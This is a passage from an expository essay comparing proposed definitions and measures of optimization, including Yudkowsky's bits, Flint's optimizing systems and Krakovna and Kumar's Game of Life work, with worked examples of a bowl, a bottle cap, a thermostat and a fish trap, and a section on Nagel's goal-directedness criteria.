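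Relative optimization handles the cap much better. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the cap scores zero whether the baseline is an open bottle or a room full of vapour. But a thermostat that holds a room at 18 °C through a freezing night also scores zero, because the room's state is no better in the morning than it was the night before. The measure excludes the cap by excluding everything that only maintains a good state, even when maintaining it takes a lot of work.

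Altair corrects for what a system would do by default with the measure from *draft the optimization toolbox*, which subtracts the average for a set X of starting states. Over a time t, the corrected score is

Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(state after time t | x) − average of the same quantity over X.

Altair calls this counterfactual optimization. Its definition makes the scores average to zero over the set X, so a state can have a positive score only if another state has a negative one.

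The counterfactual scores for the bowl and the cap are the reverse of what one would want. Every ball in the model bowl gains 2.9 bits per second wherever it starts. If X consists of balls in the same bowl, each gains exactly the average and so scores zero, even though it moves to its target. The example for the cap has ten full bottles, one of them capped, and puts half the baseline probability on keeping the water. A bottle that keeps its water stays at 1 bit, and one that loses it drops to zero. If the nine open bottles all lose their water, the average change is −0.9 bits, so the capped bottle scores +0.9, even though the cap only does what it always does.

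A commenter on the draft doubted that counterfactual optimization was the right tool for the cap. They thought the cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in if someone changes its surroundings, and they expected the example to come up under robustness instead. This seems right, because the calculation for the ten bottles would be the same if a person guarded one of them and refilled it after every spill.

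Another criticism is that the measure leaves the tester to choose when to stop. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that it isn't clear whether any time limit is the natural one. A tester who stops when the system has roughly converged still has to choose a test of convergence. Doubling the time doubles the model ball's relative optimization. The post also points out that a ranking can't compare gambles. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets either the second best or the fourth. The order of the outcomes doesn't determine which agent does better, because that depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes.

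Bits can supply the missing numbers by turning each state's place in the ranking into a value. But the post shows that choosing the agent with the highest expected counterfactual optimization is then the same as choosing the one with the highest expected value at the chosen time. The starting state's score and the average over X are the same for every agent, so subtracting them doesn't affect the comparison. The post concludes that the ranking may not be a very useful foundation if the calculation reduces to ordinary value maximization.

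### Targets chosen after the event

So far the target has been obvious, but the formula also allows a tester to choose it after seeing the outcome. A ball on a flat table rests wherever someone left it. If the tester declares that exact spot the best possible outcome, the ball has hit an extremely small target. In a continuous space the spot has probability zero, so the score is infinite. Altair discusses this problem in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) and thinks probability theory has already solved it.

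His analogy is with coin flips. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row with probability 1/1,048,576, the same as any other particular sequence of 20 flips. People nevertheless suspect the coin after 20 heads but not after a jumbled sequence. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand that the coin always lands heads, then after 20 heads the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it does. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone rigged the coin to produce one particular jumbled sequence, that chance is shared among about a million sequences, so after any one of them the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against rigging. Similarly, an optimizer aimed at exactly the spot where the ball lies would explain the outcome perfectly, but it was very improbable beforehand.

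Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, to judge which targets are plausible in general. A string of heads has a short program, and so do the binary digits of pi, even though they look random to anyone who doesn't recognize them. Another reason he expects real targets to be simple is that an optimizer that stores its target is only part of the world, so the stored target must be much smaller than a complete description of the world's state. Yudkowsky similarly required that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of events.

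Penalizing complicated targets works well for the ball on the table. If the table has 10,000 equally likely spots, hitting one is worth 13.3 bits, but specifying which one also takes 13.3 bits, so the net score is zero. The penalty excludes targets that nobody would have proposed in advance, so it doesn't exclude the bowl, the cap or the thermostat, whose targets are obvious and short to describe. "The lowest point of the bowl" takes the same number of bits to describe however close the ball gets. Even if that description takes 20 bits, the model ball is close enough to offset them after 7 seconds. "The water is in the bottle" and "the room is near 20 °C" are also short descriptions.

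Altair also thinks the problem rarely arises in practice, since people who worry about an optimizer are worried about something in particular. For an optimizer that controls the outcome from one region of the system, he suggests two other checks, which he finds more intuitive. One is to test whether it still reaches the target in other environments. The other is to look inside it for a stored criterion and for sensors that control its actions.

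*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes a measure that doesn't require choosing a target. The post argues that it would be silly to call a machine that makes paperclips unintelligent because it produces so few staples. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy and other resources, so the post suggests rating an agent by how well it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals such as acquiring them. A bowl, a cap and a thermostat would all score very low, as they should. But the proposal is a rough definition of intelligence and would be too narrow as a definition of optimization. The post notes that an agent whose goal was to die as quickly as possible would score badly. So would Flint's program for computing the square root of two, which has no use for extra resources.

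### Entropy without an observer

Kolmogorov complexity may also help with the baseline. Optimization looks like a reduction in entropy, since a system that could have started in many states ends up in a few. Entropy is usually defined over a probability distribution, so it seems to depend on what someone believes. Daniel C argues in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that this is odd for a quantity that is supposed to measure how much work a system can do, because the amount of work shouldn't change when an onlooker learns something.

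Daniel C proposes using algorithmic entropy instead. In the simplest case, this is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the system's state. Ebtekar and Hutter develop the physics of this quantity in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023). It can be defined without first choosing a probability distribution or which large-scale properties to track. Its value depends on the computer that runs the program, but Daniel C cites an argument that the value differs little between any two realistic computers.

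Describing a typical position in the bowl to the nearest square millimetre takes about 14.9 bits, and describing one within 1 cm of the middle takes about 8.3. The ball has therefore gained 6.6 bits by this measure, the same as before.

The laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world can never turn into the same state. If a ball ends up in the middle wherever it started, a record of the starting point must survive somewhere else. Daniel C lists three ways in which an agent can reduce the entropy of one part of the world without breaking this rule. It can release waste heat into the surroundings. It can store the entropy it removes in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does when it sorts gas molecules by watching them and operating a small door. If it already has information about the system, it can use that information to clear the system's copy without increasing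 entropy anywhere. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about someone who forces a switch from an unknown position into the one that saves the world. The switch loses one bit of entropy, and the surroundings gain one bit as heat that nobody cares about.

The cap does none of these things, because the entropy of the water in the bottle doesn't fall. The ball releases heat through drag, and the thermostat's heater also releases heat, so the same description covers both. It would also cover a puddle that freezes overnight, since ice is more ordered than water and the heat goes into the air. Using algorithmic entropy makes the baseline less subjective, but the definition still includes systems that merely settle, and a fall in entropy by itself doesn't identify which outcome the system was aiming for.

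### Conditions that no new measure meets

Suppose that everyone agreed on the baseline and the target. There would still be the question of how to turn them into a number. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon had done for information. They started with a default distribution p over outcomes, a distribution q that results from some action, and a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a value. In a follow-up, they listed six conditions that a measure should meet:

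1. It changes continuously with p, q and u.
2. It stays the same if someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number.
3. It stays the same if someone adds a constant to all of them.
4. It is zero if the action leaves the expected utility unchanged.
5. It is higher for an action with a higher expected utility.
6. The score for a mixture of two actions is the corresponding average of their scores.

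Their informal seventh condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. They thought a good measure should be more than expected utility under a new name.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes of an action, fails three of the six criteria. It isn't continuous, because a small rise in one outcome's utility can make it equal to another's, which suddenly enlarges the target. It isn't zero when an action changes nothing. If eight outcomes are equally likely, an action that leaves them equally likely still scores 1.1 bits. It can also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the outcome with utility 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to either of the other two with equal probability scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

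MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the six conditions leave almost no choice. By the sixth, the score for an action must be the average of some score f(x) over the outcomes x that it might produce. Since f assigns a number to each outcome, it is itself a utility function. By the fifth, f must rank all uncertain prospects in the same order as u. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two utility functions can do this only if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so f(x) = αu(x) + β with α positive. The fourth condition fixes β by making the average of f under the default distribution zero. The only thing left to choose is the scale, α. One measure that meets all six conditions is

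(expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ is a fixed outcome that is better than another fixed outcome x₂.

The numerator is the gain from the removal test, with the default in place of the missing part. On a freezing day the thermostat's gain is 18 degrees, which is divided by the 20 degrees between a perfect room and an unheated one to give 0.9. The cap gets 0.94 if keeping the water is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. A measure that meets all six conditions therefore has the same false positives as the removal test, and the same difficulty with backups.

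MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the theorem moderately strong evidence that no choice of the scale α is interesting. It doesn't completely prove that the project is hopeless, because α can depend on p and u in complicated ways, and they allow that some clever choice might be interesting.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth condition. His idea is to measure how much an action disturbs the world, and then to count only the disturbance that the result required. For the amount of disturbance between the default p and another distribution r, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

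D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/r(x)).

The score is the smallest D(p‖r) among all distributions r that are at least as good as the one achieved. An agent that changes the world drastically to get a small benefit scores no more than one that gets the same benefit with a small adjustment. If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and the score's magnitude is the smallest disturbance that would restore the original expected utility. This definition meets the first five conditions, but it no longer assigns scores to single outcomes, only to distributions of them.

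This measure is more interesting than rescaled expected utility, but it doesn't solve the problem with the cap. If a capped bottle has a 99% chance of keeping its water for a year and an open one has a 5% chance, the cap scores 6.0 bits. If the open bottle has a 98% chance, the score falls to 0.006 bits. If the baseline is another capped bottle, the score is zero. The proposal changes how the comparison with the baseline works, but someone still has to supply the baseline.

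The fifth condition is also open to question. A commenter imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or commit a robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth condition gives it the higher score, although the robbery is much harder. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. This disagreement about what the measure is for also affects the three systems, since a bottle cap that keeps all the water in does very well if judged by its result but gets no credit if judged by difficulty.

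A test based on optimization power needs only the first level of access when the baseline covers the whole system, and the second when the baseline leaves out one part. Either way, someone has to supply the ranking and the baseline. If the test requires at least 3 bits, the bowl passes against a baseline where the ball could be anywhere inside it, the cap passes against one where the molecules could be anywhere in the room, and the thermostat passes on a freezing day against one where the room is unheated and the weather is random. All three fail when the baseline is another working bowl, cap or thermostat.

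## Counting the disturbances a system recovers from

A ball that someone pushes up the side of the bowl rolls back, but a capped bottle doesn't regain water that someone has spooned out. Flint builds his definition on this difference, so it seems to need neither a baseline nor a decision about which part is doing the optimizing. The definition in *The ground of optimization* comes down to three conditions:

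1. From any state in the basin of attraction, it tends to move into the target set.
2. The target set is smaller than the basin.
3. It still tends to move into the same target set after perturbations.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x, then repeatedly computes the slope of (x² − 2)² and moves x a small step downhill until the slope is almost zero. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next step begins to correct it, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

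The basin is smaller than Flint claims. He says it contains every number that the computer can store as the guess, but some of those numbers fail with his step size of 0.001. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414, and overwriting it with 0 makes the program stop at once, because the slope there is zero. After 30, the next two guesses are about −78 and 1,800, and they keep growing until the computer can no longer represent them. The program does recover from every number between 1 and 10, so a test limited to that range would miss these failures.

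### Flint's verdicts

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. Flint considers it a weak one because it doesn't recover from many other changes. For example, it would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube.

A tree is much more robust. Flint imagines one in a sealed region 100 metres across, with soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree still grows to full size, though in a different shape. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk.

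The capped bottle fails because its target is no smaller than its basin. Flint takes both to be all the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle. The bottle also fails the third condition, because a molecule placed outside it doesn't tend to go back in. Flint thinks this is the same failure, since if escaped molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target. He compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't move toward any smaller set of states.

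Flint also excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table and a satellite in orbit. If someone moves one of the billiard balls, they all come to rest in different places. If someone nudges the satellite, it enters a new orbit and stays there.

But both verdicts depend on the choice of target. Billiard balls on a real table always stop, however they are disturbed along the way. The states in which all the balls are at rest form a much smaller set than all their possible positions and speeds, so with that target the table is an optimizing system. One commenter made a similar point about the satellite, which loses speed to the thin air around it and tends to end up as burnt debris on the ground. Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a loop of target states, which seems to contradict his verdict.

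### Getting the cap to pass

Flint's verdict on the cap seems right if the target is "all the water is in the bottle". The removal test doesn't distinguish keeping water in the bottle from bringing it there.

The same bottle passes with a different target, though. (This example, the fish trap and the calculations in the rest of the section do not come from a published source.) Taking out a 5 ml spoonful of water leaves 5 ml of air in the bottle. Shaking the bottle breaks the air into bubbles that spread through the water, then rise and collect under the cap. The target "all the air is under the cap" covers only a small part of the possible arrangements, and the bottle returns to it after every shake. The cap is necessary too, because shaking an open bottle would spill the water.

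Chantiel, a commenter on Flint's essay, imagined water in an upturned bottle cap. The water evaporates, so the cap tends to become dry from a wide range of starting states. Flint couldn't simply dismiss this as an increase in entropy, because in a sealed container the vapour might condense into a puddle with the same entropy as the original water. Any heat released would increase the total entropy, but people and robots also give off heat when they work. Flint replied that the original example was about a cap on a bottle. He agreed, however, that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system. He compared it to a ball rolling down a hill and said that neither has anything resembling agency.

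Another commenter imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, every water molecule outside the bottle would eventually hit the cap and enter. The commenter thought that Flint's choice of basin was arbitrary and that the basin should always be larger than the target, so that the system's behaviour determines whether it counts as an optimizer. The one-way cap would then pass and an ordinary cap would fail. However, no passive cap could do this to water vapour, because it would act like a Maxwell's demon without a memory and compress a gas without using any energy.

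A fish trap avoids this problem because the fish provide the energy by swimming. Suppose a wire cage takes up a thousandth of a pond containing 20 fish. Its entrance is a funnel that narrows toward the inside, so fish can easily swim in but never find the way out. If each free fish has a 5% chance of entering each hour, an average of about six are still free after one day and 0.5 after three days. The target is tiny compared with the basin, since 20 fish spread at random through the pond would all be in the cage with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If someone tips the fish back into the pond, nearly all of them will be in the trap again three days later.

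Under Flint's definition, a closed cage with the fish already inside fails for the same reason as the capped bottle, which is that nothing moves toward the target. The trap differs from the cage only by having a funnel. It is equally rigid, has no sensor and doesn't react when a fish swims past the entrance, but the funnel is enough to make an optimizing system under the definition. People who reject the cap because it is only a rigid object will want to reject the trap too, but rigidity is not why the definition excludes the cap.

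### What "smaller" means

Flint doesn't specify how to compare the sizes of the basin and the target. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting states doesn't work if there are infinitely many of them. In the bowl, for example, the points within 1 cm of the middle can be paired one to one with the points in the whole bowl, so by counting, the two sets are the same size. Comparing areas is more sensible, and by area the target is 1% of the basin.

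According to the post, the right measure is probability, even when the number of states is finite. If the target has fewer states than the basin but is more probable, reaching it was likely to happen anyway and isn't optimization. Suppose a ball is already within 1 cm of the middle of its bowl 95% of the time. The rest of the bowl has 99 times the area of this target, but the ball is 19 times more likely to be in the target. Comparing the two sets by probability is reasonable, but the tester then has to choose a probability distribution, which is the baseline problem again.

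Flint seems to judge the ball and the universe by different measures. The universe tends toward maximum disorder, but he says it isn't an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one, because nearly all of its possible states are already disordered. The target set is therefore almost as large as the basin.

The ball would fail by the same count. A 5-gram marble that rolls down from the rim of a bowl 5 cm deep releases about 2.5 millijoules of heat, which the atoms of the bowl and the air can share in an enormous number of ways. If the tester counts every arrangement of the atoms, there are about e^(6 × 10¹⁷) times as many with the marble at the bottom as with the marble at the rim, as one would expect from the second law of thermodynamics. The target is smaller than the basin only if the tester ignores the heat and considers just the ball's position. That is sensible, because people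 usually care where the ball is and not where the heat went, but it makes the size of the target depend partly on what the tester cares about.

### Perturbations and attractors

In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the third condition is redundant. By definition, a system in the basin moves to the target, so it will still do so after a perturbation that leaves it in the basin. The rest of the definition describes an attractor, which in mathematics is a set of states that a system tends toward from a wide range of starting conditions. Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close.

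Kosoy is right if the description of the basin includes everything that might change. If the tester describes the ball only by its position, turning the ball into a cube leaves it in the basin but stops it from reaching the bottom. The third condition is useful here as a reminder to consider changes that the description leaves out. Once the description includes the ball's shape, a cube halfway up the side is a state outside the basin, and the third condition adds nothing.

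Testing for recovery therefore measures how far the basin extends. It can also miss optimization that happens in a single step. A program might find the lowest point of a curve by solving one equation. If someone changes a number in its memory halfway through, the answer will probably be wrong, even though the program is optimizing in the ordinary mathematical sense. Flint could reply that the basin is all the states in which the computer is ready to run the program. The program would then pass, but only because the tester had left out the perturbations the program can't handle.

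### Breadth as the criterion

One could accept that balls and fish traps meet the definition and still distinguish them from better optimizers by how many disturbances they can recover from. Flint does this by adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball alone gets stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. Flint concludes that the system with the robot is more robust and so optimizes more strongly.

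A commenter suggested distinguishing bottle caps from genuine optimizers in the same way, since a genuine optimizer achieves its result in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones. The commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap dedicated to staying on its bottle and equipped with manufacturing arms. Humans couldn't expect to get it off, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in a much narrower range of circumstances. Someone replied by asking how to count and weight the environments, since a boulder outperforms a human at some tasks in most of the circumstances likely to arise.

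This is a serious problem for any test based on breadth. Suppose a tester tries six perturbations on the ball, with and without the robot.

| Perturbation | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ball elsewhere in the valley | Recovers | Recovers |
| Push the ball | Recovers | Recovers |
| Put a barrier across the slope | Fails | Recovers |
| Spread deep mud on the slope | Fails | Recovers |
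| Turn the ball into a cube | Fails | Recovers |
| Grind the ball to powder | Fails | Fails |

The ball alone recovers from two of the six disturbances, and the system with the robot recovers from five. But Flint points out that the robot also introduces new ways to fail. For instance, a tiny change to its memory could reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Disabling the robot would do less harm, since the ball would still roll down by itself. If the tester's list also includes twelve fatal changes to the robot's circuits, the robot system recovers from 5 of 18 (28%), while the ball alone still recovers from 2 of 6 (33%).

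Someone who wanted the robot system to score higher than the ball alone could leave both systems unchanged and replace the single barrier in the list of perturbations with barriers of 100 different heights, all low enough for the robot to reach over. The robot system would then recover from 104 of 117 perturbations, or 89%, and the ball alone from 2 of 105, or 2%.

### Where the weights could come from

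To prevent this, the tester has to give each kind of perturbation a weight that doesn't depend on how many entries it has on the list. The weight could be how often that kind occurs. Suppose that out of every 1,000 perturbations in the valley, 500 move the ball, 400 push it, 60 are barriers, 30 are mud, 5 turn the ball into a cube, 4 destroy it, and 1 reverses the robot's goal. The ball alone then recovers from 90% and the robot system from 99.5%. These percentages stay the same whether the tester lists one kind of circuit fault or twelve.

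*Draft: The optimization toolbox* supports this approach. It argues that people care about robustness because they don't know what will happen, so a measure of robustness should start from a probability distribution over states and look at the range of results.

Weighting by frequency works less well for the superintelligent cap. In an earlier calculation, an ordinary cap on a kitchen shelf had a 99% chance of keeping its water in for a year. If the superintelligent cap has the same job, it can be at most 1 percentage point better. It would do much better only in situations that rarely arise, such as a team of engineers spending a month trying to get it off. The tester could give more weight to hostile situations, but would then have to decide what the opponent may do. An opponent who could rewrite the superintelligent cap's code might defeat it easily, while the ordinary cap has no code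 to rewrite.

The tester could also weight perturbations by size, so that failing after a tiny change counts more than failing after a large one. The toolbox draft discusses measuring how quickly the result changes as each property of the system varies. But it says these rates may not always be comparable, because properties such as a particle's position and momentum have different units. If the tester switches from seconds to minutes, the effect of changing momentum by one unit becomes 60 times smaller, while the effect of changing position by one unit stays the same.

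The most useful weights probably come from the purpose of the test. An engineer worried about sabotage should give a lot of weight to changes in the robot's memory, and one worried about landslides should give more weight to barriers and mud. They may then disagree about which system is more robust without either being wrong.

### An exact version in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life avoids the problem of units because every perturbation switches cells on or off. The toolbox draft proposes an experiment with a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly produces small moving patterns called gliders. The experimenter would flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 steps and count the gliders, then repeat for every cell. Altair expected most flips to either leave the number of gliders unchanged or destroy the gun, but he had not yet run the experiment.

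Krakovna and Kumar (2021) give exact versions of Flint's ideas in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They call any complete state of the board a pattern. To test a pattern p, they place it in a context c, which is another pattern that represents the surroundings. They do this by copying the live cells of p, along with a border one cell wide, over whatever was there in c. The result is a new board, c(p). A property P is a set of boards, and it corresponds to the target set. Their definition is then:

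p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches P at some step.

The basin of attraction for p and P is the largest set of contexts for which this is true. Each perturbation is part of the starting board, so there is no separate condition about perturbations. To make something hit the pattern after 50 steps, the tester puts a glider at the right distance. This fits well with Kosoy's objection, although it leaves out changes that someone makes from outside while the board is running.

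Their equivalent of the ball in a valley is an eater, a pattern that can destroy a glider on collision and then return to its original form. If the board contains only an eater and some gliders heading for it, the eater ends up alone. Their equivalent of the bottle cap is a block, a square of four live cells that stays the same unless something touches it. They classify the eater as an optimizing system but not the block, which merely continues to exist and is easy to disrupt.

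Krakovna and Kumar later noticed a problem with this. In the Game of Life, a live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three, so a single live cell in an empty area disappears at the next step. If someone scatters a few isolated cells around a block, too far away to affect it, the board soon contains only the block again. The block now has a target smaller than its basin, just as the eater does. So does any finite pattern, if the test is whether it outlasts stray cells like these. Krakovna and Kumar add that this makes the criterion "not very interesting". The criterion also gives a false positive for the block, which was supposed to represent the bottle cap.

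A commenter didn't mind counting every finite pattern as an optimizing system and gave the example of two planets on a collision course, 20 light-years from Earth. Whatever people on Earth are doing, the universe as a whole reliably moves toward a state in which the planets have collided. The commenter suggested that the definition might need some notion of independence between optimizing systems. Such a notion would help with the block, since the stray cells die whether it is there or not. But the tester has to run the board without the block to find this out, which requires the second level of access.

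Even the exact definition doesn't specify how to measure size. Krakovna and Kumar think a pattern looks more like an optimizing system if it is robust in more contexts and for a smaller property. To measure a property's size, they consider counting its boards, counting the live cells on them, measuring the smallest rectangle that contains those cells, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the property, but they don't find any of these clearly correct. Some limit on size is necessary, because otherwise P could be the set of all boards that contain the pattern p. Every pattern would reach that target immediately in every context, just as a capped bottle immediately reaches the target of having its water inside.

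### Accepting the bowl

Many of these false positives don't matter to someone who is willing to call the ball in the bowl an optimizing system. Flint thinks there is a continuous range of systems between the ball and the robot, so he sees no reason to look for a sharp boundary. Dovetail also counts simple attractors, although it acknowledges that optimization usually interests people because it is surprising or impressive. It treats agents as a special type of optimization process that seems particularly dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to change things.

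This position also has a practical motivation. In a comment on *introduction to optimization*, Altair welcomes the fact that many people are working directly on agents, but he suspects that things would be much clearer if everyone first agreed on a framework for optimization. It could be easier to identify what is special about agents after describing what they have in common with simpler systems.

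The main drawback is that calling something an optimizing system then conveys very little about it. An unheated room also qualifies. On a freezing day it cools to 0 °C from any higher temperature, and it does so again if someone warms it up. Switching on the thermostat changes the target to 18 °C and makes the room approach it ten times as fast, but the room passes the test either way. Filan's programmer would learn almost nothing from hearing that a trained controller is in the same category as a cooling room. They want to know whether the controller is trying to achieve something, and the answer now depends on how "agent" is defined.

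Kosoy raises a similar objection about risk. Anyone worried about optimizing systems in general would also have to worry about pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. Both problems need very different solutions than AI risk does. Kosoy would reserve "agent" for systems that also learn what kind of world they are in.

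Accepting the bowl as an optimizing system doesn't settle whether the capped bottle is one too. Dovetail says that people wouldn't normally consider a capped bottle sitting still to be an optimizing system, but the bottle with 5 ml of air in it passes Flint's test for the same reason as the ball. It is probably best to make the verdict relative to a target. Dovetail already does something like this by defining an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of states. The capped bottle is then an optimizing system for collecting air under the cap but not for keeping water in. The disadvantage is that nobody can say whether something is an optimizing system without specifying a target.

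Flint's test needs only the first level of access, because the tester only has to start the whole system in different states, disturb it and watch what happens. The tester still has to supply the target, and measuring breadth also requires weighting the perturbations. The bowl passes, but only as a weak case. The cap fails if the target is "all the water is in the bottle" and passes if it is "all the air is under the cap". On a freezing day, the thermostat passes with a target of 17 to 19 °C, and the same room without a thermostat passes with a target within a degree of freezing.

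## Requiring the correction to be independent of the disturbance

Philosophers of biology encountered the problem of the ball in the bowl decades before Flint. They wanted to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning purposes or minds, so that one definition would cover a woodpecker hunting for grubs, a tadpole growing into a frog and a homing torpedo. Many relied on two conditions that resemble Flint's. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for whatever pushes it off course. A ball in a bowl meets both conditions. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such systems the equilibrium problem. Ernest Nagel tried to solve it by also requiring that whatever cancels a disturbance be able to vary independently of it.

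### Feedback and the source of the energy

The debate began with an essay that grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

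Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, deliberately considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its structure. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for what it does. Behaviour is passive if the energy comes directly from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object, as with a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it works by negative feedback, meaning that the object's distance from the goal controls what it does next.

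Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine that steers toward a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and swing more widely each time until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is clearly trying to drink, but a test based only on where the water ended up would not detect this.

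The energy condition excludes the ball in the bowl, because all the energy in its roll comes from whoever lifted it up the side. But whether it excludes the thermostat depends on where the tester draws the boundary. A unit on the wall that only switches a furnace on and off controls energy that stays outside it, so its behaviour is passive, like the bird's. If the tester includes the furnace, the behaviour is active.

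The condition also lets in systems that have no controller. A large tank of water at 20 °C, in good thermal contact with the room, could warm it just as the thermostat and furnace do. The tank supplies the heat from its own store, so an observer who ignores structure has no reason to call the furnace's behaviour teleological and the tank's not. (This example and the calculations in the rest of the section do not come from a published source.)

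The weakest part of the definition is that it counts behaviour as purposeful whenever an observer "may" interpret it as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this was vague, but thought the concept of purpose too useful to give up. In 1950 Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the essay highly original but disputed its account of purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that year with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls steered it. This is a fair defence of applying the same analysis to people and machines, but it gives no way to tell which machines have purposes.

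Israel Scheffler raised a separate problem in 1959. Lee and McShea (2020) explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that people can look for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, but an object that doesn't exist can't send back signals to guide the search. In a way, the thermostat has the same problem. If the room never reaches 20 °C on a freezing day, the thermostat never receives a signal from a room at that temperature. It compares the actual temperature with a setting inside the unit. Pointing to that setting is a sensible answer to Scheffler, but it requires looking at the structure that Rosenblueth and colleagues had left out.

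### Nagel's condition

Other philosophers tried to describe the behaviour more exactly. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the distinguishing mark, but this does not exclude the ball. Gerd Sommerhoff's concept of directive correlation, from *Analytical Biology* (1950), is more helpful. An event such as a fall in the outdoor temperature affects both the surroundings and the system's response to them. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if, over a range of such events, the two match in the way the goal requires, even though they could have failed to match.

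Nagel discussed goal-directed systems in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in his 1977 lectures, "Teleology Revisited". His main example was human blood, which stays about 90% water. If someone drinks a lot or sweats heavily, the kidneys change how fast they take water out of the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. Nagel held that this system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized. In addition to plasticity and persistence, he required the variables that govern the system to be independent, or "orthogonal", a requirement he took from Sommerhoff. Within certain limits, any value of one variable has to be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

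The heated room shows what he had in mind. Nothing in physics prevents a heater from running at the wrong rate. If someone disconnects the thermostat and sets the heater by hand, the room can settle at any of these temperatures:

| Outdoor temperature | Heater adds 0.9 degrees per hour | Heater adds 1.8 degrees per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 9 °C | 18 °C |
| 10 °C | 19 °C | 28 °C |

All four combinations are possible, but only two keep the room near 20 °C. The thermostat produces only those two, and the explanation has to include how someone connected the parts.

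A pendulum can't combine a displacement with the wrong correcting force. If a 1 kg bob is 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of 1.7 newtons, never with the smaller force it exerts at 5 degrees. Likewise, a ball 6 cm from the middle of the model bowl always moves inward at 6 cm per second. The displacement fixes the correction, so Nagel didn't count the return to the middle as goal-directed.

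Read this way, the condition also excludes several systems that passed Flint's test. An unheated room cools at a rate set by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Bubbles in a capped bottle rise because of their buoyancy, which no part of the bottle adjusts. The cap pushes back against the water exactly as hard as the water pushes against it, and can't do otherwise until the thread gives way.

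### Which variables have to be independent

Unfortunately, Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant. Bedau goes through several possibilities and rejects all of them.

| What the condition requires | Why Bedau rejects it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet below it |
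| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | It excludes most goal-directed systems, in which the two balance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself creates | It admits a marble in a bowl, because someone could shatter the bowl |

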